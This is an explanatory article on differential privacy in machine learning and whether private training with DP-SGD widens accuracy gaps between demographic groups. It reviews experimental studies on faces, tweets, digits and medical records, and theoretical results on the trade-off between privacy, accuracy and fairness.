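# Fairness and privacy in differentially private machine learning

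## Differential privacy, private training and group fairness

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistics drawn from confidential databases, and the US Census Bureau, Apple and Microsoft have since used it. It matters in machine learning because an attacker can sometimes tell from a trained model's outputs whether a particular record was in the training data, or even recover parts of the record. Private training reduces that risk but usually lowers accuracy, and the loss is not always equal across groups. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Yao and Juarez (2025) trace the first evidence of this to experiments in which underrepresented groups lost more accuracy than others. Researchers disagree about why this happens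 and whether it can be avoided, and much of the disagreement depends on details of the privacy guarantee, the training method and the fairness measure.

### The guarantee

The definition compares two runs of a randomised algorithm M, such as a training procedure that takes in a dataset and returns a model. One run uses a dataset D. The other uses a neighbouring dataset D′, which differs from D in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

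Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, any outcome is about as likely with a person's record in the data as without it. The number ε, the privacy budget, sets how far the two probabilities may differ, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ is a small allowance for failure. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, explains why δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. The definition alone would permit an algorithm that exposes each record with probability δ. With a million records and δ = 10⁻⁵, that would expose ten people on average. The usual training methods do not fail in this way.

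A survey technique from 1965 is a simple example of DP. An interviewer asks a sensitive yes-or-no question, and the respondent secretly flips a coin. They answer truthfully if it lands heads, and otherwise flip again and let the second coin pick the answer. The respondent therefore gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the false one with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3. Cyffers (2025) points out in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that this is DP with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and that people trusted the technique long before DP was defined.

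The privacy guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows, because the factor e^ε rises from about 2.7 at ε = 1 to about 2,981 at ε = 8. These factors limit the success of a membership inference attack, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. If the attacker's false alarm rate, the share of non-members they wrongly identify as members, is α and δ = 0, the share of true members they can catch is at most the smaller of e^ε·α and 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − α). *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to interpret published guarantees. With a 1% false alarm rate, the attacker can catch at most 2.7% of members at ε = 1, hardly better than the 1% expected from blind guessing. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which is practically no protection.

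That last figure overstates the risk for most real training runs. An (ε, δ) pair describes the worst algorithm that satisfies it, and actual methods usually protect better. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) calculated the full limit on an attacker for one run at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. With 10% false alarms, an attacker could catch at most 61% of members, whereas the pair alone would allow more than 99.9%. Their conversion tables give about 15% for ε = 1 at the same δ, so ε = 8 protects much less than ε = 1 but still limits an attacker. The redistricting data from the 2020 US Census are a more extreme case. The Census Bureau published ε = 19.61, but Terada and colleagues found that, at 1% false alarms, the underlying guarantee limits an attacker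 about as well as ε = 4.25 with δ = 0.

Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 a strong privacy guarantee for machine learning and ε ≤ 10 a reasonable one, and they acknowledge that the looser figure partly reflects how much noise models can tolerate. Strong privacy sharply reduces accuracy when a model is trained from scratch. In results that Gomez and colleagues reproduce, a classifier trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8 and only 56.8% at ε = 1. On the much larger ImageNet benchmark, Cyffers contrasts 39.2% accuracy for fully private training at ε = 8 with about 90% for the best non-private models.

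### Neighbours, composition and groups of records

Two papers that both report ε = 8 may have different privacy guarantees, because definitions of neighbouring datasets vary. Under some definitions, two datasets are neighbours if one has an extra record; under others, they are neighbours if one record is replaced with a different one. A replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so Ponomareva and colleagues consider a guarantee for replacement roughly twice as strong at the same ε. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each photograph is a record, a person who contributed fifty photographs has far less protection than the reported ε suggests.

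Two properties make DP practical. First, further processing of the output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. Second, guarantees compose, so if an analyst runs several private algorithms on the same data, the combined release is still private, with ε and δ each no larger than the sum of their separate values. For example, ten releases at ε = 0.5 have a combined ε of at most 5. This bound is very loose for long sequences of steps, and tighter theorems exist.

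Group privacy extends the guarantee from one record to k records, with ε growing to roughly kε and δ to k·e^(kε)·δ. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a case in which each user supplies up to 20 examples to a model trained with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example. For a whole user, the guarantee weakens to ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. The same rule limits how much a small group of people can affect the model. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, ten people who join a dataset together can change the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, however unusual and informative their records are.

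### How DP-SGD trains a model

Most private neural networks are trained with DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method. SGD repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction of parameter change that would increase the model's error fastest), and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Adding noise only to the finished model would require a useful bound on how far one record can shift the final parameters, and nobody has one for deep networks. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) therefore limits each record's influence at every step. The algorithm works as follows.

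1. Sample a batch. Each of the N training examples enters independently with probability q = L/N, which gives L examples on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch. Ordinary SGD needs only the average, and this extra work is the slowest part of private training.
3. Clip each gradient by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length and C is the clipping threshold. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.5 passes through unchanged and a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size. Its direction stays the same.
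4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by L and update the parameters with a small step against the result.
7. Record the privacy cost of the step, then return to the beginning until training ends.

The noise multiplier σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the clipping threshold C. After clipping, one example can add a vector of length at most C to the sum, so at σ = 1 the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate equals the most that any single example could contribute. The final ε depends on σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps and the chosen δ, but not on C, because doubling C with σ fixed also doubles the noise. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that some papers use σ for the standard deviation itself, without dividing by C, which makes their noise levels look comparable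 with those in other papers when they are not. Noise is added once per batch, so dividing by a larger batch size L leaves less of it in the average gradient.

Accounting for the privacy budget is hard because training may take thousands of steps. Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant, which tracks the distribution of the privacy loss instead of adding up the ε of each step. For a run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gave ε ≈ 1.26. The best general theorem available before it gave 9.34 for the same run, so the improvement came entirely from the proof. The usual calculation assumes that each batch is a fresh random sample, but many programs shuffle the data once and read through it in order. Ponomareva and colleagues describe reporting the stronger sampling-based figure for such runs as common but inaccurate.

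Most of the fairness research concerns DP-SGD, though there are other private training methods. In PATE, for example, models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels, with noise added to the votes, and a student model learns from the results. DP-SGD applies the same clipping threshold and the same noise to every example, regardless of the person's sex, race or age, but it can still affect examples differently because their gradients differ.

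### Measures of group fairness

Individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly, is formally close to DP. In *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks*, Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2022) recall a 2012 proof that individual fairness generalises DP. However, the "individuals" in that correspondence are whole datasets, so it gives no guarantee about how well a model serves women compared with men. Group fairness addresses this by comparing some statistic of the model's performance across groups.

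Researchers measure group fairness with several statistics. Accuracy parity holds when the model is equally accurate for each group, and the accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in each group, whether or not they are correct. Equal opportunity requires the model to correctly identify the same share of people whose true label is positive in each group. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate in each group, which is the share of people with a negative true label whom the model wrongly marks as positive.

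Take an invented lender whose model approves or refuses loans for 100 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 45 | 8 |
| Would default | 50 | 80 |
| Would default, and the model approves | 15 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

The model is 80% accurate for both groups, so it satisfies accuracy parity, and a study that measured only accuracy would miss the other disparities. The model approves 90% of the reliable borrowers in group A but 40% of those in group B, a gap of 50 percentage points in equal opportunity. It also violates equalized odds and demographic parity, with overall approval rates of 60% for group A and 16% for group B. Its accuracy for group B comes mostly from refusals, which are usually correct because most of the group's applicants would default.

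Such disagreements also occur on real data. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks with and without DP-SGD, at ε = 5, and compared results for men and women on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. Private training increased the difference in accuracy but not the difference in AUC, which measures how reliably a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

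Two further measures do not compare groups directly. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst, 80% in the table. Excessive risk is the expected loss of the private model minus that of the non-private model, computed for one group. In symbols, for group a,

R(a) = E[L(θ̃; D_a)] − L(θ*; D_a),

where L is the average loss, D_a is the group's data, θ̃ and θ* are the private and non-private parameters, and the expectation runs over the randomness of private training. Fioretto and colleagues treat a private model as fair when R is the same for all groups. Theorists like this measure because loss varies smoothly with the parameters, but it can part company with accuracy. Suppose the probability that a model gives to the correct one of two answers falls from 0.99 to 0.60. The usual logarithmic loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51, and the prediction is still right.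 One group can therefore bear much more excessive risk than another with no change in the accuracy gap.

### Three questions that studies often mix

Papers on "the fairness of private learning" conflate the claims that a private model is less accurate for some groups than for others, that privacy widened this gap, and that the model performs poorly in absolute terms for the worst-off group. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

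A researcher can check for an accuracy gap between groups using only the private model and a test set, but the test set must be large enough. With 100 test cases in a group, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A gap may have nothing to do with privacy, since non-private models often have one too.

To measure how much privacy widened the gap, researchers subtract the gap of a comparable non-private model from the private model's gap. They call this difference disparate impact. Some researchers give the private model the settings, such as the learning rate, that worked best without privacy, while others tune each model separately, and this choice can affect whether privacy appears to have widened the gap. Excessive risk also measures a change from a non-private model, so if that model already performs badly on group B, equal excessive risk across groups leaves the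 problem in place.

The accuracy gap between groups can narrow even as the worst-off group's accuracy falls. Suppose a non-private model has 95% accuracy for group A and 85% for group B, a gap of 10 points. A private version at a moderate ε scores 90% and 72%, which widens the gap to 18 points. A version at a very small ε scores 60% and 55%, which narrows it to 5 points. By that measure, the last model is fairer than the non-private one, although group B's accuracy has fallen by 30 points.

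Demelius and colleagues cite experimental work from 2020 in which tighter privacy could reduce differences between groups by making the model's predictions more random, which lowered overall accuracy. In the loan example, a lender that decided by coin flip would average 50% accuracy in both groups and satisfy every parity measure in expectation. A lender that refused everyone would also satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly, but it would turn away every reliable borrower. Its accuracy would be 50% for group A and 80% for group B, so on accuracy alone it would appear to favour group B, which has fewer good borrowers.

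## The view that private training costs small and difficult groups the most

On this view, DP-SGD widens accuracy gaps because it reduces accuracy most for groups with few training examples, groups whose data are hard to learn, and groups for which the non-private model already performed badly. DP-SGD limits how much any single example can change the model. This hardly matters for a common pattern, which the model can learn from thousands of examples, but it makes a rare pattern harder to learn because each of the few examples must change the model a great deal. DP-SGD also adds noise of a fixed size, which obscures a weak signal more than a strong one.

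In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) gave this view its first broad experimental support. They compared models trained with and without DP-SGD on four fairly realistic tasks, then used handwritten digits to look for the cause. They set δ at 10⁻⁶, aimed for ε below 10 and measured fairness by each group's accuracy.

### Faces, tweets, species and next words

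The face experiment tested whether private training reduces a model's accuracy at predicting gender from photographs more for darker-skinned faces. The researchers combined 29,500 lighter-skinned faces from Diversity in Faces, a collection of Flickr photographs, with 500 darker-skinned faces from another collection, UTKFace. They took a network pretrained on the public ImageNet photographs and trained it privately for 60 epochs, or passes through the data, at ε = 5.69 and ε = 9.16. The non-private model was already less accurate on darker-skinned faces, and private training widened the gap.

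Two features of the design weaken this result. The 5,000 test images had the same proportion of darker-skinned faces as the training data, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned faces, too few for a precise estimate. The darker-skinned faces also came from a different collection, so differences between the two sets of photographs may account for part of the loss.

For the second task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. They trained private versions at ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99. Every model was almost perfect on Standard American English, but the private models lost much more accuracy on African-American English than the non-private one did.

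However, the researchers had altered the tweets to make the task easier, because after two days of training a private model with ε below 10 still could not match the non-private one. They gave 90% of the tweets a special emoji that identified both the sentiment and the dialect. A model could therefore do well by learning the meanings of four emojis, two of which appeared in only about 450 tweets each. The private models' poor results on African-American English show that DP-SGD can fail to learn even a very clear cue if it is rare, but they are weak evidence of how well private models handle the dialect itself.

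The third task was to sort 60,000 photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection into eight broad classes. Birds, the largest class, had 20,574 images, and ray-finned fishes, the smallest, had 1,119. At ε = 4.67 the private model nearly matched the non-private one on the large classes but did significantly worse on the small ones. Both models classified reptiles well, although that class had relatively few images. Private training took about four days, compared with eight hours without privacy, so the researchers completed only one full private run, with settings they had chosen after a few short trials. Other settings might have produced a different gap.

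The last of the four tasks was to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. It used federated learning, in which many users train copies of a shared model on their own data and a central server combines their updates. The private version clips each user's whole update and adds noise to the total. ε was above 10 because the researchers could not involve enough users in each round to lower it.

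The private and non-private models had almost the same average accuracy, a little over 18%, but the private ones predicted a narrower range of words and favoured very common ones. They were less accurate than the non-private models for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about as accurate for users with large vocabularies, and much more accurate for users with extremely small ones. Many users in this last group posted mainly emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder that was trivial to predict. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say in their introduction that users with bigger vocabularies lose out, but these results only partly support that. They do show that average accuracy can stay the same while some users gain and others lose.

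### The digit experiment

The most informative experiment used MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. Bagdasaryan and colleagues cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of every other digit. They then compared the model's accuracy on 8s with its accuracy on 2s, which it seldom confuses with 8s.

Without privacy, the model reached 97% accuracy on the digit 8 and 99% on the digit 2. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, accuracy fell to 77% on the 8 and 98% on the 2, widening the gap from 2 points to 21. Scarcity alone cannot explain the drop on the 8, since the non-private model reached 97% with the same 500 images.

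The researchers next applied the two parts of DP-SGD, clipping and noise, separately. Accuracy on the digit 8 was 93% with either one alone. Each part by itself lowered accuracy by 4 points, but together they lowered it by 20, far more than the sum of their separate effects.

To explain this, the researchers tracked the length of the gradients for each digit. A long gradient means the model still has to change a lot to classify those images correctly. Without clipping or noise, the average gradient for the 8 started at 12, compared with less than 3 for the other digits, and after ten epochs all of them were below 1. With both clipping and noise, the average gradient for the 8 rose to 170 and was still 110 when training ended after 60 epochs, while those for the other digits fell from 23 to 11.

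A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Clipping at a threshold of 1 shrinks a gradient of length 110 to less than a hundredth of its size, so those few images could not make the large correction the model needed. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, found this explanation counterintuitive and expected long gradients to be less affected by noise than short ones. That is true without clipping, and the researchers suggest this is why noise alone did little harm. But DP-SGD clips gradients before adding noise, and the noise is about as large as what remains. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write in their *Author Response for Submission 8969* (2019) that clipping without noise mainly slows learning, because the small corrections can still add up over time.

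None of the other settings they tried removed the gap:

- **Privacy level.** At ε = 3.87, 6.23 and 9, the private model's gap was at least 20 points even with the best clipping threshold they found for each. The non-private model's gap was under 3 points.
- **Batch size.** Larger batches narrowed the gap but weakened the guarantee, since the noise multiplier stayed the same. Moving from 128 to 512 images per batch raised ε from 4.35 to 9.16, so some of the improvement came from giving up privacy.
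- **Training length.** Going from 30 to 300 epochs raised ε from 4.8 to 14.4, but accuracy levelled off below that of the non-private model.
- **Class size.** Both kinds of model did worse on the 8 as its images became scarcer. With only 50 images, the private model could not learn the digit at all at any ε below 10.

The usual remedies for imbalanced data are also hard to combine with DP-SGD. If a developer shows the model the rare examples more often or gives errors on them more weight, each of those examples could affect the model more than the privacy calculation allows for.

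Later work supports the digit result. In 2025, Demelius and colleagues repeated the comparison at ε = 5 with about 90% of the 8s removed, using many combinations of training settings. DP-SGD lowered accuracy and widened the gap in every combination except those where the non-private model also performed badly. On other datasets, the effect of tuning is in dispute. Xu and Chen (2026) give the result some theoretical support in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*. They derived a limit on each group's loss in a small network trained with DP-SGD, and that limit rises as the group's share of the data shrinks or its distinguishing features become fainter.

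### "The poor become poorer"

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also claimed that private training reduces accuracy most for the classes where it was already lowest, a pattern they called "the poor become poorer". If they are right, a developer could predict which groups would lose the most accuracy by checking which ones a non-private model classifies least accurately. These could include groups that are not small but whose data are hard to learn.

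Their main evidence comes from a second face experiment, in which they trained a model on 60,000 images from Diversity in Faces to estimate people's ages. They divided people into 72 subgroups by age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller subgroups, and the largest losses were in subgroups where the non-private model was already weak. Chance would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a subgroup that scored badly through bad luck with one model would usually do better with the next. But the researchers presented these results as scatter plots without a trend line or statistical test, and the NeurIPS reviewer who doubted the gradient explanation objected that such plots show very little.

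The same reviewer saw little support for the claim that complex classes lose more accuracy regardless of their size. The paper does not define complexity, and reptiles did well even though there is no evidence that they are simpler to recognise than other animals. To separate complexity from size, the reviewer argued, the researchers would have to show that groups of the same size lose equal accuracy. In the digit experiment, the researchers had chosen the 8 because the non-private model missed it more often than any other digit, so the scarce class was also a hard one. They responded by citing the Reddit users with complex vocabularies as evidence that complexity matters, but those results were mixed.

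### Limits of the 2019 evidence

The ε values in the study are somewhat too low. Bagdasaryan and colleagues calculated ε for each training run separately, although they trained repeatedly on the same data and each run uses up more of the privacy budget. For the digits, they also calculated ε as if the dataset still had 60,000 images, when removing most of the 8s had left 54,649. A larger dataset gives a smaller ε for the same noise. The accuracy losses therefore came with weaker privacy protection than the paper reports.

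The charts comparing groups have no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much the gaps would vary between runs. The researchers also measured fairness only by accuracy. They argued that equal opportunity did not apply because none of their tasks had an outcome that clearly benefits a person the way a loan does. It is therefore unclear whether private training would affect error rates in lending or hiring in the same way.

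The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the claim about complex classes also criticised the ratio of about 60 lighter-skinned faces per darker-skinned face, which does not match the population of the United States or the world. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that they had chosen it to study underrepresentation rather than to copy any real population. They also agreed to clarify that their findings apply to DP-SGD and not necessarily to differential privacy in general.

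### Hospital records and chest X-rays

Medicine is a good field for testing this view because patient records are sensitive and the rare cases are often the ones that matter most. In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues trained models on the records of 21,877 intensive-care stays and on 112,120 chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, where 1 is a perfect ranking of patients and 0.5 is no better than chance.

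Private training made the models much worse, especially where positive cases were rare. For predicting death in intensive care, the AUC of a simple linear model fell from 0.82 to 0.60 at ε = 3.54, and that of a neural network fell from 0.79 to 0.53 at ε = 2.65. The drop was smaller for predicting whether a patient would stay longer than three days, as about half do, where the linear model's AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.60. On the X-rays, the average AUC across 14 diseases fell from 0.84 to 0.49 at ε = 0.84, so the private model was no better than chance on average.

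Strong privacy cannot fully explain the X-ray result. The researchers also trained a version with so little noise that its privacy guarantee was meaningless (ε of about 174,000), and its AUC was already down to 0.51. A different model or different training settings might have done much better.

The fairness results do not fully support the early view. Suriyakumar and colleagues compared Black and white patients in the intensive-care data, and men and women in the X-ray data, on AUC, rates of positive predictions and both kinds of error. Private training had little effect on any of the gaps between groups. They attribute this to the overall loss of performance, which left some models performing close to random guessing for all patients.

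They therefore looked at influence, an estimate of how much each training record helps or harms the model's prediction for a given test patient, but only for the linear model that predicted death. The most helpful group of training records was the small minority of patients who had died when the model was trained without privacy, and the survivors when it was trained with privacy. Similarly, the most helpful records for predicting outcomes for Black patients came from other Black patients in the non-private model and from white patients in the private one.

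The averages behind the second result are less clear. The influence of Black training patients on predictions for Black test patients fell from 0.44 to 0.12 (positive values mean the records helped). The influence of white training patients on the same predictions fell from 0.48 to −0.40, so their records became harmful on average. These averages are all small compared with the variation between patients. The analysis suggests that private models rely less on the records of small groups, which is consistent with the early view, but it does not show that Black patients received less accurate predictions as a result.

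### Faces, text and audio at three privacy levels

Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, tested the view on a wider range of data, with ε at roughly 10, 5 and 1. They repeated each experiment three or five times, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues had not reported doing. The tasks were to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, sort blog posts by topic, judge whether customer reviews were positive, and predict the volatility of a company's share price from recordings of its chief executive. They defined the groups by gender, combined with hair colour for the photographs and with age for the blogs and reviews.

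The table shows the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups under ordinary training. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task and measure | No privacy | ε ≈ 10 | ε ≈ 5 | ε ≈ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour (accuracy) | 0.556 | 0.746 | 0.734 | 0.770 |
| Blog topic (F1) | 0.108 | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.136 |
| Share-price volatility (squared error) | 0.302 | 0.328 | 0.557 | 0.573 |
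| British reviews (F1) | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.037 |

Every private model in the table has a wider gap than its non-private counterpart, and Hansen and colleagues report the same pattern for another set of American reviews. The pattern is clearest in the photographs, where blond men made up 1,387 of about 163,000 training images, or less than 1%. At ε ≈ 1, overall accuracy fell by only 2.2 percentage points, from 95.4% to 93.2%, but the gap between groups grew by 21.4 points, which a developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss.

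Most of that widening had already happened at ε ≈ 10, so even a loose guarantee hurt the smallest group considerably. For the blogs, the gap was widest at ε ≈ 10 and narrowed slightly as privacy became stricter. Stronger privacy therefore does not always widen the gap, even when every private model has a wider gap than the non-private one.

The other two results are weaker. The test data for the reviews had only 200 examples from each group, so an increase in the gap from 0.018 to 0.037 could easily be due to chance. The training data for the audio task had 333 calls by men and 42 by women, and the test set probably included only about a dozen by women.

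Hansen and colleagues then trained models with group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, which gives a small group little weight. Under Group DRO, privacy had the opposite effect on the photographs, narrowing the gap from 0.514 without privacy to 0.056 at ε ≈ 1. The model did much better on blond men than under ordinary private training, though overall accuracy fell from 95.3% to 87.3%. The researchers suggest that Group DRO works well only when something stops the model from fitting its training data too closely, and that the noise in DP-SGD does this.

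Strict privacy narrowed the gap under Group DRO in four of the five datasets, but sometimes lowered overall performance unacceptably. On the American reviews, the overall F1 score fell from 0.899 to 0.342. On the audio task, the gap grew from 0.221 to 0.421. This was also the only task for which the researchers trained a model from scratch instead of starting from one pretrained on public data.

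## The view that privacy and accuracy for rare groups conflict in principle

Experiments with DP-SGD cannot show whether a better private method would avoid the loss of accuracy for small groups, so several theorists have studied what any private algorithm could achieve. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) describes the result as a three-way trade-off between privacy, accuracy and fairness. The theorems behind this view rest on very different assumptions, and some theorems mainly concern groups with one training record or none.

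### Exact fairness under pure differential privacy

In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) asked whether a private classifier can have equal error rates across groups. They reported that privacy can rule out exact equality even when the algorithm knows the whole population, so a shortage of data is not the reason. Specifically, they argued that under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), no algorithm can satisfy equal opportunity and be more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer.

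Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their proof. The proof requires a classifier to have different true positive rates for two groups in a particular population, but both rates are 1. Agarwal could not repair the argument but proved a stronger theorem in another way. If an algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy and always produces an approximately fair classifier, whatever the population, it can only produce constant classifiers.

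The proof starts with a classifier that the algorithm has some chance of producing from a training set of n records. Changing one record can shrink that chance by a factor of at most e^ε, so it cannot fall to zero. Replacing all n records one at a time can produce any other training set of the same size, and the chance is still at least e^(−nε) times what it was. The algorithm could therefore produce the same classifier from any training set of that size, so the classifier has to be fair for every population.

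Only a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same decision, can meet that requirement. Any other lending model refuses some applicant in one group and approves some applicant in the other. Agarwal constructs a population in which everyone has the same features as one of these two applicants. Nearly everyone in the refused group would repay, and nearly everyone in the approved group would default. The model then rejects every reliable borrower in the first group and accepts every reliable borrower in the second.

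This theorem has little bearing on real models. The conflict arises because the theorem requires that the algorithm never produce an unfair classifier for any population, however strange, even with a probability as tiny as e^(−nε). Strong privacy is not the cause, since the theorem holds for any finite ε, even ε = 1,000, which gives practically no privacy. Agarwal acknowledges that real populations are probably less strange, and that an algorithm could count as fair if it produced fair classifiers with high probability.

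Under that looser standard, Cummings and colleagues proved that a private learner can be approximately fair with high probability and, given enough data, nearly as accurate as the best classifier of its type. They also gave an efficient algorithm that is private, useful and approximately fair. Allowing δ to be slightly above zero also helps, and Agarwal cites two algorithms from 2019 that satisfy equalized odds this way. DP-SGD also has δ above zero, so Agarwal's theorem does not apply to it.

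Requiring exact fairness can greatly reduce accuracy even without a privacy requirement. Pinzón et al. (2024) proved in *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* that for some data sources, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity exactly is a constant one.

### Why rare examples matter for accuracy

A more serious argument for the conflict rests on how real data are distributed. In a collection of bird photographs, for example, a few subpopulations, such as a particular species in a particular pose and setting, are common, while a "long tail" of others appear once or not at all in a given training set. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model trained on such data must memorise rare examples to be as accurate as possible.

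The argument concerns examples that are the only ones of their kind in a training set of n records. Some come from subpopulations that make up about 1/n of the population, so similar cases will probably appear again and the model should learn their labels. Others are outliers so rare that learning them is useless. A learner cannot tell the two apart from a single example, so its best strategy is to learn both.

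Feldman measures the memorisation of a label as the probability that the model predicts it correctly when the example is in the training data, minus that probability when the example is left out. A label counts as memorised if this difference exceeds some constant, such as 0.5. Pure differential privacy limits the difference to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) if neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record. The limit is 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1, so a private model at ε = 1 cannot memorise any label by the 0.5 standard.

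To calculate the cost, Feldman assumes that the learner knows roughly how frequencies are distributed but not which subpopulations are common, and that labels carry no information about frequency. Any algorithm then satisfies

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples it gets wrong).

The factor τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training data:

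τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The proof adds up the cost of each mistake. If the model mislabels a subpopulation, it will be wrong whenever a case from that subpopulation comes up, so the mistake costs as much accuracy as the subpopulation is frequent.

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are the only ones from their subpopulation. Since τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000, getting all of them wrong would add about 8 percentage points to the error. A learner that guessed among ten equally common classes would get a tenth of them right, so guessing would add about 7 points to a lowest possible error of about 15%. With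 two classes, it would add 4 points to a lowest possible error of 8.5%.

This loss of accuracy depends on how subpopulation frequencies are distributed. If every subpopulation is either common or far rarer than 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, memorising single examples barely improves accuracy. Feldman's model also treats each subpopulation as one unit, although real examples within it, such as photographs, differ. Feldman therefore assumes that learning one example also improves predictions for similar ones, and shows that this holds for nearest-neighbour methods and some linear classifiers.

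Some evidence suggests that real data behave this way. Feldman cites work by Carlini and colleagues in which the images that private models misclassified were mostly outliers or unusual examples. In a follow-up study, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang removed memorised examples from standard image datasets, and the resulting models were significantly less accurate. Other researchers have since found similar effects in language data, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), though it remains unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets.

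### The limit for a group with one record

Feldman's theorem concerns average error, but a simple calculation shows what privacy can do to one rare group. Suppose the group has a single training record, all its members share the same label, 0 or 1, and nothing else in the data helps to predict it. Let a be the probability that the model predicts 0 for the group when the record has label 0, and b the probability that it predicts 1 when the record has label 1. The two training sets differ in one record, so pure differential privacy requires

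a ≤ e^ε(1 − b) and b ≤ e^ε(1 − a).

Adding these gives a + b ≤ e^ε(2 − a − b), which rearranges to

(a + b)/2 ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

The left side is the model's accuracy for the group, averaged over the two possible labels. The average matters because a model that always predicted 0 would have 100% accuracy if the label were 0 and 0% if it were 1. The limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, which is hardly better than a coin flip, and rises to 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5. A non-private model could reach 100% by memorising the record.

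If the group has k records, all with the same label, kε takes the place of ε, as in group privacy. The limits rise quickly with the number of records:

| Training records in the group | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 57.4% | 95.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 73.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 95.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

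*How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) describes a learner that reaches the accuracy limit for a group with one record. It flips each training label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), then assigns each group the majority label among its records. At ε = 1 it flips 27% of labels, so it is right 73% of the time about a group with one record. With three records it is right 82% of the time, while the limit is 95%. The table therefore shows upper limits on accuracy, and an actual method may do much worse.

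A small δ barely changes the limits. They are somewhat looser if neighbouring datasets differ by an added or removed record. But DP-SGD usually restricts a record's influence more than its reported ε requires, so a real model at ε = 5 could be far below 99.3%.

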